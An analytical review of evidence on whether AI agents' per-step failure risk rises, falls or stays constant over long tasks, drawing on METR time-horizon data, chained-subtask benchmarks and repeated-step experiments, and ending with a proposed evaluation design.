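No model's interval lies wholly above one in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, so repeated runs provide no support for a falling hazard. But they don't rule it out for every model, because the interval for Claude 4 Opus, using pairs from different batches, runs from 0.37 to 1.19.

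The evidence for a *rising* hazard is strong in the older release but much weaker in the newer one. When Zhao kept only tasks timed on humans, no frontier model's interval lay entirely below one in the newer release. Wider intervals are probably part of the reason, because this restriction excludes tasks whose lengths experts estimated, which Nguyen and Fithian report were 29% of the 228 tasks. The estimates also rose, with the median over all models in the newer release going from 0.66 with every task to 0.78 with only tasks timed on humans. It was 0.98 with only expert-estimated tasks, but that figure covers just 13 of the 20 models, so the comparison is rough.

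Both parts give a higher median than the whole, so mixing the two kinds of task may itself lower the estimate. This can happen if the two kinds differ in difficulty and their shares change with task length. Expert estimates are especially common among METR's longest tasks. In an artificial example with a true value of 0.5, a mix that changed with length gave estimates of 0.32 or 0.70, depending on the details.

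GPT-5's estimate in the older release is another reason to be careful with the result. It is 0.30, which makes $a$ about 3.3, so doubling the length of a task would multiply its cumulative hazard by about ten. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time at a one-hour task would succeed about 36% of the time at a two-hour version and almost never at a four-hour one. The more likely explanation for such a steep decline seems to be that GPT-5 almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and that human time only loosely predicts which. Errors that compound during a run could also produce it. Zhao leaves both explanations open, because reading $a$ as a change *within* a task requires the prefix assumption, which can't be tested with METR's data.

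Zhao's model predicts that the shift for three successes in three runs is 1.58 times the shift for two in two. In the newer release, the two shifts gave significantly different estimates of $1/a$ for 5 of 20 AI models, when about one would be expected by chance, so Zhao's model doesn't fit every agent. But in a separate analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for four successes in four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run. Under Zhao's model, constant hazards would make it four times shorter. The observed ratio corresponds to a $1/a$ of about 0.6, close to Zhao's median.

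### What can break the result

Runs launched together may share a server fault, or a model may repeat nearly the same actions each time. Their results are then similar for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, which makes the estimate of $1/a$ too low and makes it too easy to conclude that the hazard rises. In an artificial example, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate from the true value of 0.5 to 0.37.

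This is why Zhao also compared runs from different batches, counting a new batch whenever at least an hour passed between launches. Pairs within a batch agreed about as often as pairs from different batches, but the test would usually fail to detect a correlation of 0.1. For the frontier models in the older release, the test's interval includes a correlation that would explain the whole result. The comparison across batches is better evidence for those models, though it would still fail if a fault lasted for several batches.

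Selective reruns cause a different problem, because the method needs at least two runs per task. If an evaluator reruns mainly the tasks that an agent failed, the analysed tasks will be unusually hard for the agent, by an amount that depends on their length. In an example with a true value of 1, including each task with a probability equal to the agent's chance of failing it gives an estimate of 1.14, while using the chance of success instead gives 1.73. Both selection rules hide a rising hazard, but others could have the opposite effect. We can't tell from METR's outcomes alone whether tasks were selectively rerun.

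Random errors in the human times usually make $1/a$ too high. If the recorded times scatter around the true ones with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.2, the estimate rises by about 6%, or by 11% with a factor of 2.8. Correcting for this kind of error would strengthen the case for rising hazards. But if the *true* times scatter around the recorded ones, as when an expert gives the same round figure to a group of different tasks, there is no bias and the correction overshoots. The usual method of adding noise and extrapolating back doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

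Dropping tasks that all models solve, or that none solve, can raise the estimate. This filter is more tempting because such tasks seem to carry no information about which model is better, but it removes many of the tasks on which repeated runs agree. The short tasks that remain tend to be unusually hard for their length, and the long ones unusually easy. In an artificial example, filtering gives an estimate of 1.69 when the true value is 1. In simulations that used METR's actual sets of tasks and runs, filtering raised the estimate by 0.15 to 0.32, while the unfiltered estimates were off by at most about 0.02. An evaluator who filtered the benchmark this way could easily find a constant or falling hazard that wasn't there.

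The test for direction also assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that does not fit this assumption, but it mainly affects models with short horizons, so it casts less doubt on the frontier results.

### Chains of subtasks

Experiments that directly vary the amount of work do not rely on human time. They usually compare an agent's success rate on a chain of steps with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, which is the rate expected if errors are independent.

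The direction of any departure depends on how errors go together. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when errors are independent and 90% when the errors always occur together. In general, if each step fails with probability $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=(1-\epsilon)^2+\mathrm{Cov},$$

where Cov is the covariance between the two successes. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) makes the same point about agents that work out sales tax. Accuracy on a whole case exceeds the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and falls below it when handing work from one step to the next introduces new errors.

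Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested whether multiplying the pass rates of single subtasks predicts the pass rate on a chain. They built 13 simulated business systems with up to 20 subtasks each, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. Nineteen models attempted the subtasks alone and in chains, with five runs of each. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so independent errors would give a pass rate of $0.949^{20}$, or 35%, on chains of 20. Its actual pass rate on those chains was 72.7%. Only eleven systems had chains that long, so the 90% interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but it excludes 35%. Across all models and nine of those systems, the pass rate was 74.4%, compared with a prediction of 41.4%.

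Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. An agent can therefore skip some of the 20 subtasks and avoid the risk of failing them. Many probably do, since successful runs made a median of only 14 tool calls.

Failures also clustered in particular chains. Two of the nine systems had pass rates of 4.2% and 17.9% on chains of 20, and they account for about 169 of the 219 failed runs. The other seven had a combined pass rate of about 92%, almost the same as for single subtasks. In most of the failed runs, the agent did the work correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. The fall from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on long chains therefore comes mainly from differences between systems, not from a small risk that accumulates at every step.

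Wan and colleagues selected the nine systems based on outcomes, excluding two whose longest chains no model passed. With those two included, the pooled pass rate is 60.9%. GPT-5.5's 72.7% already includes them.

### Longer tasks that are also different tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) concluded the opposite, that success decays faster than independent steps predict. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by estimated human time into four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

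To predict the success rate on long tasks, they raised the rate on short tasks to the fourth power, treating long tasks as about four times as long. For Qwen3 30B this gives 33%, and the observed rate was 22%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted. Mistral 24B, for example, had a predicted rate of 30% and an observed rate of 63%. On medium tasks, where the prediction is the square of the short-task rate, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. The claim of faster decay therefore holds for some models and lengths but not in general, and the slight rise in success from long to very long tasks doesn't fit it.

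The four groups also contain different tasks, so comparing success across them has the same problem as METR's curve. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decay to an agent's tendency to stay wrong once it goes wrong. This explanation doesn't work for a task that needs every step to be right, because the first error already causes failure. If each step's success rate is held fixed, errors that occur together raise the chance that every step succeeds. Staying wrong matters when the agent could otherwise have noticed and repaired the error.

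*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined existing desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks. When GPT-5.5 was given all the tasks in a chain at once, it completed 24% of chains of two, 4% of chains of three and 13% of chains of four. The study had only one run per chain and no success rates for the same tasks done singly, so it can't test whether success on each task in a chain is independent of success on the others. Siu and colleagues sensibly decline to treat chain length as a measure of difficulty.

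### The same step, again and again

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a task in which every step is equally hard. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets a random word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

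To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history the model saw. With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Adding more errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still became less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were not affected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

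The correct-history test is the closest of these measurements to a within-task hazard. All runs continue to turn 100, so the average doesn't improve just because weak runs drop out. In this test, the risk of a *first* error rose over 100 turns for the smaller models and hardly at all for the large ones. Sensitivity to earlier errors makes further errors more likely and recovery harder, but it can't raise the risk of a first error because the history contains no errors yet. The task is artificial, however, and Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

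A step's difficulty can depend on its position even when every step looks easy. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row. At each step it had to number the record, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs, but the risk of a first error in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

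Much of this rise came from the design, because codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in the run. For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But false alarms on new codes also rose, from 1 of 3,860 to 39 of 3,740, perhaps because the model had more codes to confuse them with.

Serval also shows why error counts and hazards can differ greatly. When irrelevant text preceded each record, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong number, because the model kept counting from its mistake. The risk of a *first* numbering error was 0.7% per step. An average over all lines would count one early slip as hundreds of separate errors.

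Risk may be higher early in real runs. In the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses, the fault that led to failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. This is only weak evidence of a falling hazard, because the annotation rules require the earliest such fault to be marked, and the longer an agent continues after a mistake, the earlier the mistake appears as a percentage of the run.

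### Why the directions differ, and how to settle it

These experiments disagree partly because they compare long work with different baselines. Wan and colleagues compare chains with the same subtasks done alone, but don't require the model to complete every subtask in the chain, which favours long chains. Khanal and colleagues compare long tasks with different, shorter ones, so any extra difficulty in the long tasks counts as an effect of length. Sinha and colleagues require the model to complete every step and keep its errors visible to it, which makes long runs harder.

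The product formula should work best when steps share no history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in more than a million steps. For each step, fresh model calls received only the information they needed and voted on the move until one answer had a large enough lead. Earlier text can't build up in such a system, so it can't cause risk to rise.

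To settle whether risk changes within real tasks, an evaluator needs the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. Zhao suggests using nested beginnings of a task, such as its first quarter, first half and whole, and deliberately inserting errors. The evaluator would have to grade every stage, including those the agent could otherwise skip. Starting runs at different points would then separate the possible causes. For a task with 20 stages, the useful starts at stage 20 are these:

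| How the agent reaches stage 20 | What its success there depends on |
|---|---|
| Fresh start from a correct saved state, with no history | The difficulty of the stage itself |
| Correct state and a correct history of 19 stages | Difficulty and the length of the history |
| Correct state, but a history that contains repaired mistakes | The same, plus the effect of seeing earlier errors |
| Uncorrected mistake in the state | The agent's ability to recover |
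| Its own work from stage 1, with no mistakes so far | The hazard among surviving runs, including selection |

Comparing the first two rows shows whether a long history raises the risk at a stage of fixed difficulty. Repeating the comparison on many tasks prevents one unusual final stage from determining the result. If the stages don't depend on each other, the evaluator can also shuffle them so that late stages are no harder on average than early ones.

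Small changes in risk would still take many runs to detect. If a long history raised the chance of failure at a stage from 1% to 2%, the evaluator would need about 1,200 independent runs from each kind of start for the difference to reach two standard errors. Saved states greatly reduce the computation needed, because each run covers only one stage.
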